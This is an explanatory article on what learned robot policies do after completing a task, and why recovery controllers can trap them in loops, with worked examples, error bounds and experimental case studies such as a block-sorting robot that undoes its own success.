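# What learned agents do after they complete their task, and why attempts to bring them back can fail

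## Why training often says nothing about what follows success

A learned controller is a program that steers a machine. Engineers train it from examples or by trial and error instead of writing its rules by hand. Training usually consists of many short runs of one task, and each run stops when the task succeeds. In use, the controller keeps receiving camera images and sending movement commands after success unless something switches it off, and training may never have included that situation.

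### One robot and one cup

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. Many times a second, it takes in camera images and its joint positions and makes a small movement. Its *policy* is the learned rule that turns what it observes into its next action. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi et al., 2024) defines a policy as a function from states to actions or, more strictly, from states to the probability of each action. In current robots, this function is a neural network. A policy whose network builds on a pretrained vision-language model and takes an instruction along with the images is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA).

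An *episode* is one run of the task, from a starting state (here, the cup on the table) to the step at which training or testing stops it. *Completion* is the first step at which the task's success condition is true. Someone has to write that condition, which can be hard. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to wash a cup and put it away. The robot may perform every motion well and still leave the cup dirty, so cleanliness needs its own check.

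*Termination* is the ending of an episode by the environment, a time limit or the agent's own stop action. Completion usually triggers it. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, for example, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) end each episode after a fixed number of steps or when the agent reaches a successful state, whichever comes first. The *post-completion phase* consists of the steps an agent takes after completion if nothing stops it. A rule like this one leaves no steps in that phase, but for a robot working in a kitchen, the phase lasts until someone turns the robot off.

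*Training coverage* means the states that occur in the demonstrations or training episodes. For the cup robot, these are views of the arm reaching, gripping, lifting and placing, and perhaps briefly letting go. They probably do not include a view of the filled shelf with the arm idle in front of it for a full minute, which would make that view an *out-of-distribution state*, one that is rare or absent in training coverage. Gavenski and colleagues point out that a teacher visits only the states that its way of doing the task requires, and that an agent trained on too few samples may meet states about which it has no information. More demonstrations fill some of these gaps, but not the one after completion if every teacher stops recording on success.

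### What the two training objectives contain

*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy by supervised learning to copy the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. If a demonstration consists of observations o₁, …, oₙ and actions a₁, …, aₙ, it adds to the loss the amount

−[log π(a₁ | o₁) + log π(a₂ | o₂) + … + log π(aₙ | oₙ)],

where π(a | o) is the probability that the policy assigns to action a when it observes o. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the total over all demonstrations as small as possible. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, write the same objective with the sign reversed, as a log-likelihood to maximise. A hundred demonstrations of 120 steps each give 12,000 terms, and not one of them concerns step 121.

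Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward rₜ at each step, and training raises the expected discounted sum

E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ],

where E is the average over episodes, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and n is the step at which the episode terminates. If the cup robot earns a reward of 1 for completion at step 100 and nothing otherwise, then with γ = 0.99 the episode is worth about 0.37. It is worth 0.37 whether the arm would have withdrawn next or swept the cup onto the floor, because the sum ends at n. (Learning algorithms do have to assign some value to the time after the end, usually zero, and that choice can affect which endings an agent learns to seek.)

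Two policies can agree in every state that training covers and disagree everywhere else. They have the same cloning loss, and the same expected reward as long as training episodes never leave those states, so further optimisation on the same data cannot distinguish them. After completion, the network still outputs a movement, as it does for any image, but that movement is an extrapolation. It depends on which training images the new one resembles, on the architecture and on the random initial weights. Extrapolation can turn out well. For example, a filled shelf may look so much like the last frames of the demonstrations that the arm barely moves.

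How much those last frames can help depends on how the recordings end. *PermVLA* (Chen, Rui and colleagues, 2026) audited all 41 demonstrations of one task from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. In this task, an arm turns on a stove and places a pot on it. Thirty-eight demonstrations ended with a command to open the gripper and three with a command to close it. In the 38, the final stretch of opening commands had a median length of nine steps and ranged from one to 42. These counts start at the last switch to an opening command, not at task completion, so they only roughly indicate how much of the data comes after success. Still, nine steps is little training data for a policy that may run for 520 steps.

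Many current policies use *action chunking*, which means they predict a whole sequence of future actions from one observation. This can give them some training on what to do after a demonstration ends. In *Keypose or Dense?*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained policies that output 50 steps at a time, of which the robot executes eight before it takes a new observation. Where a chunk ran past the end of a demonstration, they filled the remaining steps with the final pose and the last gripper command, which trained the policies to stay put. But every observation paired with this padding comes from inside the demonstration, so the padding helps only while the scene still looks like a recorded one.

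### How small errors grow

*Distribution shift* is the difference between the states seen in training and those met in use. It begins well before the task is complete. If the cloned policy moves the arm slightly too far to the left, the next image differs slightly from anything in the recordings. The next prediction is then a little worse, and the arm moves further off. This is *compounding error*, and a low loss on recorded data gives surprisingly little protection against it. Wen and colleagues describe a driver who waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. A policy that only repeats the previous action matches this recording at every step except one, but in use the car never leaves the light.

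Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. Then

cost of learner ≤ cost of demonstrator + T²ε.

The T² comes from multiplying two factors of T. Over T steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most Tε. A single mistake can put the robot somewhere no demonstration went, where nothing limits what it does next, so it may incur the full cost of 1 on each of up to T remaining steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost is at most 10 out of a possible 100. With T = 1,000, the formula gives 1,000, which is the most any policy could incur, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning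 and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites problems on which the cost does grow this fast.

The same paper introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects the missing states. Engineers train a policy on the demonstrator's recordings, run it, and record the states it visits. The demonstrator then labels each of those states with the action it would have taken there. The engineers add the new pairs to the dataset, retrain on everything, and repeat the cycle. At the end, they keep the policy that does best on validation. Let ε be an error rate measured on states that the learners themselves visit, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε plus a constant, which is linear in T when u does not grow with T.

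DAgger's guarantee depends on u. If the cup sits an inch off its mark, the demonstrator can nudge it back in a few steps, so u is small. If the cup is in pieces, every remaining step is lost, so u is as large as T and the quadratic growth returns. The guarantee is therefore consistent with *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), which proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can beat the quadratic rate, even if the expert is deterministic and the learner takes an active part in collecting its data.

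The T²ε bound gives no forecast, not even a pessimistic one, for what happens after the shelf is filled. In the bound, ε is an average over the demonstrator's states at steps 1 to T. If the demonstrations stop at step 120, the demonstrator has no state at step 121 to include in the average, so ε is undefined for any T above 120. Entering T = 520 in the formula does not help, because ε would then have to cover 400 steps that nobody recorded.

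DAgger has the same gap if its practice runs stop on success. Continuing the runs and having the demonstrator label the states after success could close it, but someone would first have to decide what the robot should do once the cup is already on the shelf.

### Newer theory for continuous movements

The 2010 bounds suit agents that choose from a list, such as a program picking a chess move. A robot arm chooses a real-valued movement, which almost never matches the demonstrator's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives the example of a learner that sees n exact samples of a smooth function. The learner can reduce its typical error to about 1/n, but its probability of an exact match stays at zero. Under the older definition, its mistake rate ε is therefore 1 however much data it has, which makes the T²ε bound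 useless.

Their main theorem shows a worse failure, even in a setting that looks about as forgiving as control problems get. They construct a family of systems in which disturbances die away exponentially and the demonstrators are smooth and deterministic. For any algorithm that produces a smooth, deterministic imitator, there is a system in the family where the imitator's error in use exceeds the achievable training error by a factor that grows like 1.05^H, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. That factor is about 130 at H = 100 and about 17,000 at H = 200. The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator, that the learner cannot distinguish from its data, and imitating the demonstrator of one destabilises the other.

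In the simulations of a stable system, sending no commands at all gave larger errors at first, but these did not build up, and in the end doing nothing beat every learned policy tested. After a task is complete, if the surroundings are stable, as a cup on a shelf mostly is, stopping may be safer than letting the policy carry on.

The theorem does not cover less simple policies, including chunked ones, and Simchowitz and colleagues also show that ordinary behaviour cloning does well when the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. If the system itself is unstable, however, expert recordings alone never suffice in the worst case. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both chunking and broader demonstrations. Lazzati and colleagues found a worst case of order 2^H for policies that act on the current observation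 alone, against (k+1)^(H/k) for policies that execute chunks of k actions. They obtained the same improvement from policies that choose one action at a time but base it on an observation k steps old. They attribute this to older observations coming from moments when less had gone wrong. On 90 LIBERO tasks, success was 68.9% for policies using the current observation, 89.2% for chunked policies and 94.0% for delayed ones.

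Errors can grow much more slowly than the worst case. Lazzati and colleagues also derive growth of order H² for robots whose commands are target positions. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) treats the gain of the low-level motor controller as another factor in how errors spread. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tracked how an action error grows or shrinks after it enters the system, across twelve manipulation tasks. Goyal found few states where the error could confidently be said to shrink, and growth was common among the states where the rate could be determined. Most of the growth came early, so measurements over a short window can overstate long-run growth.

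So the cup robot's arm may well be some distance off the demonstrated path by the time it reaches the shelf. Like the older bound, the theorems count steps up to the end of the demonstrations, and the post-completion phase starts with whatever error has built up by then.

### Five things an agent may do next

Since neither objective settles the matter, it helps to have names for what can happen. The table applies them to the cup.

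| Behaviour | What the cup robot does after completion |
|---|---|
| Hold the goal | The arm rests or withdraws, and the cup stays on the shelf |
| Drift | The arm creeps away from where it finished, slowly and without a pattern |
| Repeat the task | The arm goes through reaching, gripping and placing again |
| Undo it | The arm takes the cup down or knocks it over, so the success condition becomes false |
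| Move away without limit | The distance from the shelf keeps growing for as long as the run lasts |

The behaviours can overlap. A robot that drifts may end up with its elbow against the cup, and one that repeats the task with the same cup has to take it down first.

Chen and colleagues ran three policies on the stove task from the same starting state and let each continue to the limit of 520 steps. One policy met the success condition at step 265 and held it to the end, although the pot leaned at about 30 degrees and the gripper was still touching it. Another met the condition at step 240, lost it four times, and finished with the condition met again but the pot lying on its side. It is hard to tell from these counts alone whether that was drift or undoing. Chen and colleagues chose this starting state because the three policies had fared differently on it before, so the runs show that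 such behaviour occurs but not how often.

Ge and colleagues give better evidence of how often policies succeed and then lose that success. Their arm had to stack one cube on another in episodes of 200 steps. They compared "dense" policies, which predict a target for every step, with "keypose" policies, which predict the endpoint of the current stage of the task. Dense policies later lost success in 10.3% of the runs that reached it, and keypose policies in 27.6%. Ge and colleagues then added an output, with its own term in the loss, that predicts whether each step of a chunk lies past the end of the task. When it predicts that the task is over, the policy stops sending commands and the motors keep their last targets. The share of runs that ended with the cube still in place rose from 71.2% to 77.4% for dense policies and from 61.1% to 77.2% for keypose ones. This is fairly direct evidence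 for the diagnosis above, because adding a term about the end of the task to the training objective removed a good part of the problem.

*WorldToken* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of repetition as well. When termination was switched off, a robot that sorts blocks by swapping them kept swapping long after the blocks were in order in several runs. None of these experiments shows an agent that moves away without limit, which a vehicle could do but an arm bolted to a bench hardly could.

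All five behaviours differ from failing the task. The third policy in the stove experiment touched the stove with the pot but never met the success condition, so its run had no post-completion phase, however long it continued. This distinction matters because most work on recovery starts from failures of this kind. A robot's ability to pick up a dropped cup, for example, does not show what it will do once the cup is on the shelf.

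Failures after completion also differ from pursuing the wrong goal. If the correct shelf was also the best lit in every demonstration, a robot might learn to put cups wherever the light is brightest. That error would appear before completion, as soon as somebody moved the lamp, and the robot would competently put the cup in the wrong place. When an arm places its cup correctly and then wanders off, a lack of training data is enough to explain it, without any hidden aim. Behaviour after completion may not show which explanation is right. Displacing the arm several times would help, because steady returns to one unintended place would suggest something like a goal, while scattered movements would not.

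A loose success condition can be mistaken for either. The stove task's condition requires the stove to be on, the centre of the pot to be inside a region above the burner, and the pot to touch the stove. It does not require the pot to be upright, so a pot on its side counted as a success. Standard scoring would have hidden this, because it stops each run the first time the condition holds and doesn't check whether it still holds at the end.

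## A worked example of a car that passes its destination and keeps trying to return

The car in this example is hypothetical, and its behaviour is simple enough to work out by hand. Unlike any agent in the experiments above, it moves away from its goal without limit. An attempt to bring it back makes it loop endlessly instead.

The car drives along a line from position 0 to its destination at position 10. At each step, the policy receives the position x and outputs a movement a. The demonstrator moves +1 per step and stops recording on arrival, so every demonstration contains the same ten (x, a) pairs, from (0, +1) to (9, +1), and none includes a movement for position 10.

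Suppose the policy is a straight line, a = b + wx, and behaviour cloning chooses b and w to minimise the squared error on the ten pairs. All ten movements are +1, so the best fit is b = 1 and w = 0, with zero error. The fitted policy outputs +1 at every position, including the destination at 10. The car therefore reaches its destination at step 10, passes it, and is at position 500 at step 500. Compounding error does not cause this, because the policy matches the demonstrator exactly on all ten pairs.

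### Adding a recovery route

A *recovery route* is the full sequence of detecting trouble, moving the agent back towards familiar states and returning control to the policy. *Hand-back* is the moment at which control returns. For the car, let a detector raise the alarm at position 12, two units beyond anything in the demonstrations. A recovery controller then drives −1 per step to the nearest demonstrated position, which is 10, and hands back. From arrival onwards, the positions are

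10, 11, 12, 11, 10, 11, 12, 11, 10, …

The detector is right every time, and the recovery controller always reaches a familiar position. But when the controller hands back control, the policy receives x = 10, as it did on first arrival, and outputs +1 again. The car is at its destination for one step of each four-step cycle.

This system scores 100% on a test that stops at first arrival, but 25% on a test that checks the position at a random late step. Two common scores differ in the same way. *Success at any time* counts a run as successful if the goal condition held at any step, so the car always passes. *Success at the end* requires the condition to hold at the last step, so the result depends on the time limit. The car passes with a limit of 50 steps but fails with 51, 52 or 53.

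The table shows what happens if the controller still takes over at 12 but hands back control at other positions, including some that might seem safer because they are further back, well inside the training coverage.

| Hand-back at | Positions in one cycle | Steps per cycle | Steps at destination | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10, 11, 12, 11 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 9 | 10, 11, 12, 11, 10, 9 | 6 | 2 | 33% |
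| 5 | 10, 11, 12, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 14 | 2 | 14% |

Position 5 is about as familiar to the policy as any position, and the policy does exactly what the demonstrator did there. The car still spends less time at its destination, because most of each cycle is spent driving back and forth. Hand-back at 9 does slightly better than at 10 only because the car crosses the destination in both directions. An earlier alarm also helps. With takeover at 11 and hand-back at 10, the share of time spent at the destination rises to 50%. No choice of takeover and hand-back positions makes the car stay, because changing them doesn't change what the policy outputs at 10.

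### When repeated returns converge

The car's policy adds the same +1 whatever the position. In many control problems, a deviation instead grows or shrinks in proportion to its size, and the goal is a resting point, so an agent placed exactly on it stays there. Let d(k) be the distance from the goal at the k-th hand-back. Between hand-back and the next takeover the policy multiplies the distance by λ, and the return then leaves a fraction ρ of it. This gives

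d(k+1) = λρ · d(k).

After k attempts, the distance is (λρ)ᵏ times what it was at the start. It shrinks towards zero only if λρ is below 1.

If λ = 1.5, ρ = 0.8 and the agent starts at a distance of 1, the policy takes it to 1.5 and the return brings it back to 1.2. The second attempt takes it to 1.8 and back to 1.44. Each attempt multiplies the distance by 1.2, so after ten attempts it is about 6.2. Yet each return reduces the distance by 20%, so an engineer who tested only the return would conclude that it works. With ρ = 0.5, each attempt multiplies the distance by 0.75, and ten attempts reduce it to about 0.06. When λ = 1.5, repeated attempts bring the agent closer only if ρ is below two thirds.

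Because λ covers all the steps between hand-back and takeover, an earlier alarm can make up for a worse return. If the deviation grows by 5% per step, a return that leaves 80% of it is good enough only if the recovery controller takes over within four steps. Given the error growth that Goyal measured, it is fair to assume that λ is above 1 for robot arms, although its actual value would vary between attempts.

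The car fails for another reason. Its return to 10 is perfect, so ρ = 0 and λρ = 0, and the loop continues all the same, because position 10 is no resting point for its policy. Adding a constant drift c between interventions covers this case:

d(k+1) = ρ · (λ · d(k) + c).

When λρ is below 1, the distance at takeover now settles at c / (1 − λρ) instead of zero. The car has c = 2 and ρ = 0, so every takeover happens at 12, two units past the destination. Even a perfect return cannot bring this distance below c.

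### Independent attempts and attempts that share a cause

Repetition can still pay off if chance plays a part. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.3 and independent attempts, at least one of five attempts succeeds in 83% of runs. But suppose instead that every attempt works in 30% of situations, and that in the other 70% something, such as glare on the lens, makes every attempt fail. Then the success rate is 30% however many attempts the robot makes. A test that allows one attempt per run can't distinguish these two cases. If every attempt fails in half the situations and each attempt works 60% of the time in the rest, the first attempt still succeeds in 30% of runs, but five attempts reach 49%, and no number of attempts gets past 50%. Giving a robot more time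 therefore helps only to the extent that later attempts can succeed where earlier ones failed.

The car's motion involves no chance, and every attempt to stay at 10 fails for the same reason. Learned robot policies do involve chance, but *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows that their attempts can be far from independent. It explains how a policy that sees only the last frame or two can fall into a cycle that no demonstrator followed. Suppose one recording passes through states A, B and C, and another through C, D and A. At C, the data support both going on and turning back towards A. If the policy chose by an independent coin toss each time, the probability of turning back ten times in a row would be about one in a thousand.

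Zeng and colleagues found that a policy which repeats a cycle once is likely to repeat it many times. They attribute this to overfitting, in which the network learns a sharply varying function instead of the actual distribution of the demonstrators' choices. In a simulated furniture task, the arm kept aligning itself with a table leg until time ran out, without gripping it. These loops occur before the task succeeds and without any recovery controller, but they show why the formula for independent attempts can greatly overestimate the chance of eventual success.

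Outside randomness may help an agent stop repeating itself. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) reports that a language model controlling a robot succeeded less often in conditions where more trials contained repeated action sequences (correlation −0.69). Moderate noise in the observations went with fewer loops and more success. This evidence is only correlational, but it fits the idea that noise makes successive attempts less alike. Noise in the car's position readings would not help it, because its policy outputs +1 for every reading.

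### Demonstrations of stopping

The most direct fix is to record what should happen at 10. If the demonstrator waits there for m steps before the recording ends, the recording gains m pairs of the form (10, 0). A policy that stores a separate movement for each position needs only one such pair to keep the car at its destination.

The straight-line policy needs many more, because one line has to fit the driving and the waiting together. Least squares now gives w = −m / (15 + 7m), and the output falls to zero at

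x = 10 + 15/m.

With one waiting step in the demonstration, the car would come to rest at 25, but the recovery controller takes over at 12 and the loop continues. With eight waiting steps, the car stops just short of 12, so the alarm doesn't go off and the loop ends, but the car is still almost two units past its destination. To bring it within half a unit, the demonstrator has to wait for 30 steps, three times as long as the drive. The effect of demonstrating a stop therefore depends on how the policy generalises from it.

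Neural networks are far more flexible than a line, but they can have a similar difficulty. *DeRail* (2026) fine-tuned a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT on 50 ordinary demonstrations and 100 recordings in which the arm was told to "remain still" and did not move for 20 steps. In 50 test runs, the arm began one of ten tasks, and the instruction then changed to "remain still". Over the next 100 steps, the gripper travelled 41 cm on average, and in every run it ended at least 10 cm from where it had been at the switch. It travelled about 8 cm in the first 20 steps alone, which was the length of the "remain still" recordings.

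The likely cause is that the model relied more on the images than on the words. The recordings of stillness began from positions across the workspace with the gripper open, while in the tests the arm was already moving toward an object, and in the ordinary demonstrations more movement followed from there. Without the extra training, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 60% of its tasks when "remain still" replaced the real instruction, and none when a uniform image replaced the camera views. In many of the scenes, the objects alone suggest the task. These results concern stopping in the middle of a task. Stopping after completion may be easier, since nothing in the scene then indicates a next movement, but the recordings would have to show the finished scene.

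### A termination rule

Alternatively, a separate rule can switch off the motors when x = 10, without changing the policy. The car then stops at step 10. The hard part becomes detecting that the car has arrived.

The recovery route is useful when the detector misses an arrival. If the detector notices 90% of arrivals and there is no recovery route, in one run in ten the car passes the destination and never returns. With the route, the car passes the destination again every four steps. If the misses are independent, the rule has stopped 99% of runs by the second visit and 99.9% by the third. But if a dirty lens causes the misses, later visits don't help, because the detector misses those arrivals too.

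In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) compared such rules for deciding when control returns to the planner, a vision-language model that issues short instructions for a VLA to carry out. Using a success detector worked consistently well, even with moderate detector error, but not with large error. Asking the planner in advance how long each instruction would take worked worst, probably because the VLA's execution times vary too much. However, the detector had access to the simulator's internal state, which a real robot's camera can't provide.

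A rule that acts at first arrival can also hide what would have happened next. The evaluator in *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026) was meant to require that the goal hold for 300 steps, but a shared component ended each run at the first step that met the goal. All 173 successful runs that used a high-level agent ended this way. In one case without verification, a block was still falling at about 1.66 metres per second when the run counted as a success. The paper therefore does not claim that its agent can stop unaided or that the results last. The car in this worked example can stop instantly, but a real car that cut its motor at 10 would keep rolling.

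### Memory of earlier attempts

The car's policy receives the same input, x = 10, when the car first arrives and each time the recovery controller hands back control. Storing one fact would be enough to distinguish the two cases. For instance, the controller could count its returns and, after the second alarm, hold the car at 10 instead of handing back control. The count would break the loop only if the controller had a rule like this for using it.

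Searching drawers creates the same ambiguity on real robots, because a closed drawer looks the same before and after a search. In *BPP* (2026) and *RoboMemArena* (2026), policies without memory repeatedly opened the same drawer.

An agent may also be unable to tell from the current scene whether it has completed its task. *MemBodied* (Pala, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated robot that exchanges two identical blocks between trays and then presses a button. After the exchange, the scene looks as it did at the start. Without memory, the robot pressed the button too early in 41 of 50 runs. With a compact memory of earlier actions and their results, it did so in 19.

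In another of their tasks, the robot inserts two batteries and has to try another orientation if a meter shows that the first is wrong. The meter then returns to rest, so the robot can no longer tell from the scene what it has tried. After a first failure, the policy without memory made a median of four further attempts and solved the task in 8 of 20 runs. The policy with memory usually needed one further attempt and solved it in 20 of 23. Memory helped less in a longer search, where the robot had to find the right order of three coloured blocks. After a rejected order, the robot built and tested a new one in only 10 of 28 runs.

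The contents of the memory also matter. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) describes an agent that had to put down a figurine but travelled between two desks for eight consecutive calls, until it ran out of steps. Its summary of its own history omitted that it had already inspected both desks. In software agents, *DeLoop* (2026) found that a note that an action had been proposed made almost no difference, with an untrained model issuing the action again in 73.9% of cases with the note and 73.7% without it. After training against loops, and with a record of what the action had returned, the model repeated a looping action in only 8.3% of cases. It still repeated actions in 36.1% of cases where an earlier call had returned something different and another try was reasonable.

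More demonstrations may not make up for a lack of memory. Zeng and colleagues added 40 expert corrections in each of three rounds, which mainly fixed clumsy manipulation. The loops persisted in policies that had learned from a demonstrator whose actions depended on the past, probably because the corrections also depended on the past. Longer observation histories did help these policies, but Hu and colleagues found that more raw history made little difference to their planner.

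### Loops in two real evaluations

*AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on 108 simulated household tasks, which the models carried out by choosing actions such as "pick up mug". Models looped often enough that the benchmark includes a rule to end a run when the same action or sequence is repeated more than eight times. A run also ends after ten impossible actions in a row, at a step limit, or when all goals are met. Weaker models' runs often ended because of repetition or a series of impossible actions, while stronger models that failed mostly ran out of steps.

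Unlike the car's loop, these loops begin before success. They often started with an error about the scene, such as treating a dirty mug as clean, and no recovery controller moved the models back. The models had a list of their previous actions and whether each had worked, but this was not enough to prevent repetition. Under these rules, the car's run would have ended at step 10 as a success.

The toilet-cleaning robot in *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (Schreiber, Burdiek et al., 2026) comes closer. It has two arms on a wheeled base, and its task has five stages, from fetching a sponge to putting it away. Several policies cycled or got stuck, often because they failed to move on to the next stage. If a stage reached its three-minute limit, a person moved the robot back to a familiar state, once per run, and let the policy continue. In this recovery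 route, the timer is the detector and the person is the recovery controller.

Schreiber and colleagues ran each of the main policies 20 times. Allowing one return raised the success rate of a VLA called π0 from 70% to 90%. The success rate of its successor π0.5, which is only partly public, stayed at 55%. After the return, the robot typically went back to the same stuck state, so π0.5 behaved much more like the car than π0 did. Moving the robot would not have fixed some of π0.5's other failures, such as dropping the sponge. Adding six seconds of visual memory to π0.5 reduced its success rate to 10%, and adding progress estimates to π0 reduced its unaided success rate to 55%, perhaps because the unfamiliar inputs made fine-tuning harder.

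The robot got stuck before finishing its task, whereas the car's loop starts after its task is complete. The experiment also included only one return per run, so it cannot show whether π0 would have succeeded on a third attempt in the runs that still failed.

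## A block-sorting robot left running after the blocks were in order

In nine runs, Yang and colleagues let their simulated two-armed robot continue after its first success. In eight of them, the robot put three blocks in the right order and then broke up that order.

### Sorting by a fixed sequence of swaps

The task, Blocks Ranking, belongs to RMBench, a benchmark of manipulation tasks that need memory. Three coloured blocks stand in a left, a middle and a right slot, and the robot has to bring them into the order 1 2 3. The demonstrator is a script. It presses a button once and then swaps pairs of blocks in a fixed sequence, with another press after each swap:

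1. middle and right
2. left and right
3. left and middle

After the third swap, it starts again from the top, and it stops as soon as the blocks are in order. The five wrong starting orders each take a different number of swaps, from one to five, so no demonstration has more than five swaps.

The task needs memory because the script, unlike a person, doesn't look at the blocks and choose the quickest swap. If a run starts with 1 3 2, the script swaps the middle and right blocks and is done. But 1 3 2 also appears after two swaps of a five-swap run, when the script next swaps the left and middle blocks. A policy that copies the script therefore has to keep track of how far along the sequence it is.

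WorldToken relies on a long history of observations. Its network condenses each observation (three camera images and the joint positions) into one vector, and a transformer reads up to 608 of these vectors, one for every 0.24 seconds, covering 146 seconds in total. The network then outputs eight actions, and the robot executes four of them before it observes again. With the full history, the policy succeeded in 95 of 100 test runs, including 15 of the 16 that needed five swaps. When Yang and colleagues gave the same network only the last eight seconds, it succeeded in 28 runs, 24 of which needed just one swap. With short histories, the robot mostly failed by stalling or putting blocks down inaccurately, and seldom by choosing the wrong swap.

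Success here requires more than sorted blocks. The right gripper must be open, and the robot must push the button down by 5 mm. An earlier version of the policy, trained with the ordinary loss, sorted the blocks in 99 of 100 runs but succeeded in only 13. In the typical failure, the deepest press while the blocks were in order was about half a millimetre. Yang and colleagues then changed the loss to favour a slightly deeper press, and this produced the policy with 95 successes. (The two versions also differ in their code, so the loss may not explain the whole gap.)

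### Nine runs without a stop at success

In the extended runs, the robot kept the same scene and its history after the first success. A run ended only when the robot made a swap out of sequence or completed no swap for 90 seconds. The table lists all nine runs. The number of returns to the target order is not in the paper, but it can be worked out from the swap sequence.

| Swaps needed | Correct swaps made | Made after first success | Returns to target order | Time of last correct swap | End of run |
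|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 30 | 5 | 856 s | Wrong swap |
| 4 | 17 | 13 | 2 | 470 s | Stall |
| 2 | 13 | 11 | 1 | 351 s | Stall |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 250 s | Wrong swap |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 222 s | Stall |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 139 s | Stall |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 139 s | Stall |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 139 s | Stall |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 139 s | Stall |

In the longest run, the robot had sorted the blocks after its first swap and then worked on for almost 14 minutes.

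To see where the returns come from, call the blocks in the three slots a b c. The three swaps turn this row into a c b, then b c a, then c b a. Their combined effect is to exchange the two outer blocks. Another three swaps exchange them back, by way of c a b and b a c. So six swaps restore any starting order, and along the way the row passes through each of its six possible orders exactly once. For a robot that starts from 1 3 2, the orders are

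132 → **123** → 321 → 231 → 213 → 312 → 132 → **123** → …

If the robot keeps going, its next swap breaks the target order, and it restores the order five swaps later. Each swap and its button press take about 28 seconds, so the target order comes back about every 168 seconds. The blocks are in order for at most 28 of those seconds, or 17% of the time. The real share is lower because the robot disturbs the row well before it finishes the next swap.

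As with the hypothetical car, the result therefore depends heavily on how success is scored. The standard test allows 210 seconds, enough for seven swaps. If every run continued to the limit and no robot stalled, only the runs that needed one swap would end with the blocks in order, and those make up 24 of the 100 test runs. The same policy would score 95% if the blocks had to be in order at any point during the run, and at most 24% if they had to be in order at the end.

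Robots stall, so the true score at the end would be different. In two of the nine extended runs, the blocks were in order after the last correct swap. In one of these, the robot followed 31 swaps with a wrong one. The robot apparently finished with its blocks sorted only in the other, which needed five swaps.

### Carrying on well, or never having learned to stop

Yang and colleagues present the extended runs as a strength, and their abstract, posted in August 2026, mentions that the robot sustained the swap sequence for over 850 seconds. They argue that no demonstration contains more than five swaps, so a policy that had memorised the recordings could not have made 31 in the right order. They conclude that the policy learned the three-swap cycle as a rule it can repeat. Five of the nine robots also continued after the start of the run had dropped out of the 146-second history, so they did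 not need to see the whole run to keep their place.

This seems right but incomplete. The script repeats the cycle only until the blocks are in order, and the robot did not learn to stop there. It could learn little about stopping from the demonstrations. A recording with n swaps contains n + 1 button presses. The script makes a swap after each of the first n presses, and the recording ends after the last one, so the only action recorded after a press is a swap. The behaviour cloning loss therefore does not distinguish a policy that would stop after the final press from one that would continue.

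Yang and colleagues trained only on observations followed by a full eight recorded actions, so they dropped the last few observations of each demonstration and lost even the little information about stopping that an ending can give. They also didn't pad the demonstrations as Ge and colleagues did, so the block-sorting robot had no examples of staying put after a finished sort. It is therefore more accurate to say that nobody taught the robot to stop than that it failed to learn. The two readings of the experiment are compatible, since the cycle that the policy learned so well also undid its work.

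Four robots stalled after their fifth correct swap, and no demonstration contains more than five. They had needed one, one, three and five swaps to sort their blocks, so three of them stopped with the blocks out of order. The fourth therefore probably didn't stop because its blocks were sorted. More likely, all four stopped because their history no longer resembled any demonstration. They finished the fifth swap at 139 seconds, and the longest demonstration lasts 146 seconds. The history window also fills up at 146 seconds and starts to drop its oldest observations, so it's unclear from these runs whether the robots stalled because they had outlasted the demonstrations or because they were losing old observations. Repeating the runs with a 69-second window might help separate the two causes, because the window would start dropping observations long before the fifth swap, and the policy still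 succeeds in 92% of standard tests with that much history.

Nine runs are enough to show that a policy with a 95% success rate can repeatedly undo its own success, but too few to estimate precisely how often this happens. If the nine were a random sample, eight continuations out of nine would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 52% and 99.7%. The sample was probably not quite random, because Yang and colleagues chose the starting scenes to cover all five wrong orders. They also ran each scene only once, with a single trained network, and call the test exploratory. The only run in which the robot made no further swap was also the only one that needed five swaps, so the rate may well depend on the mix of starting orders.

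The stopping rules may also have ended some trials too soon. A robot that stalled for 90 seconds might have started again later, and one that made a wrong swap might have gone on to sort the blocks by another path. The counts track only the order of the blocks. The robot did not have to press the button for a swap to count, so a return to 1 2 3 did not necessarily meet the full success condition.

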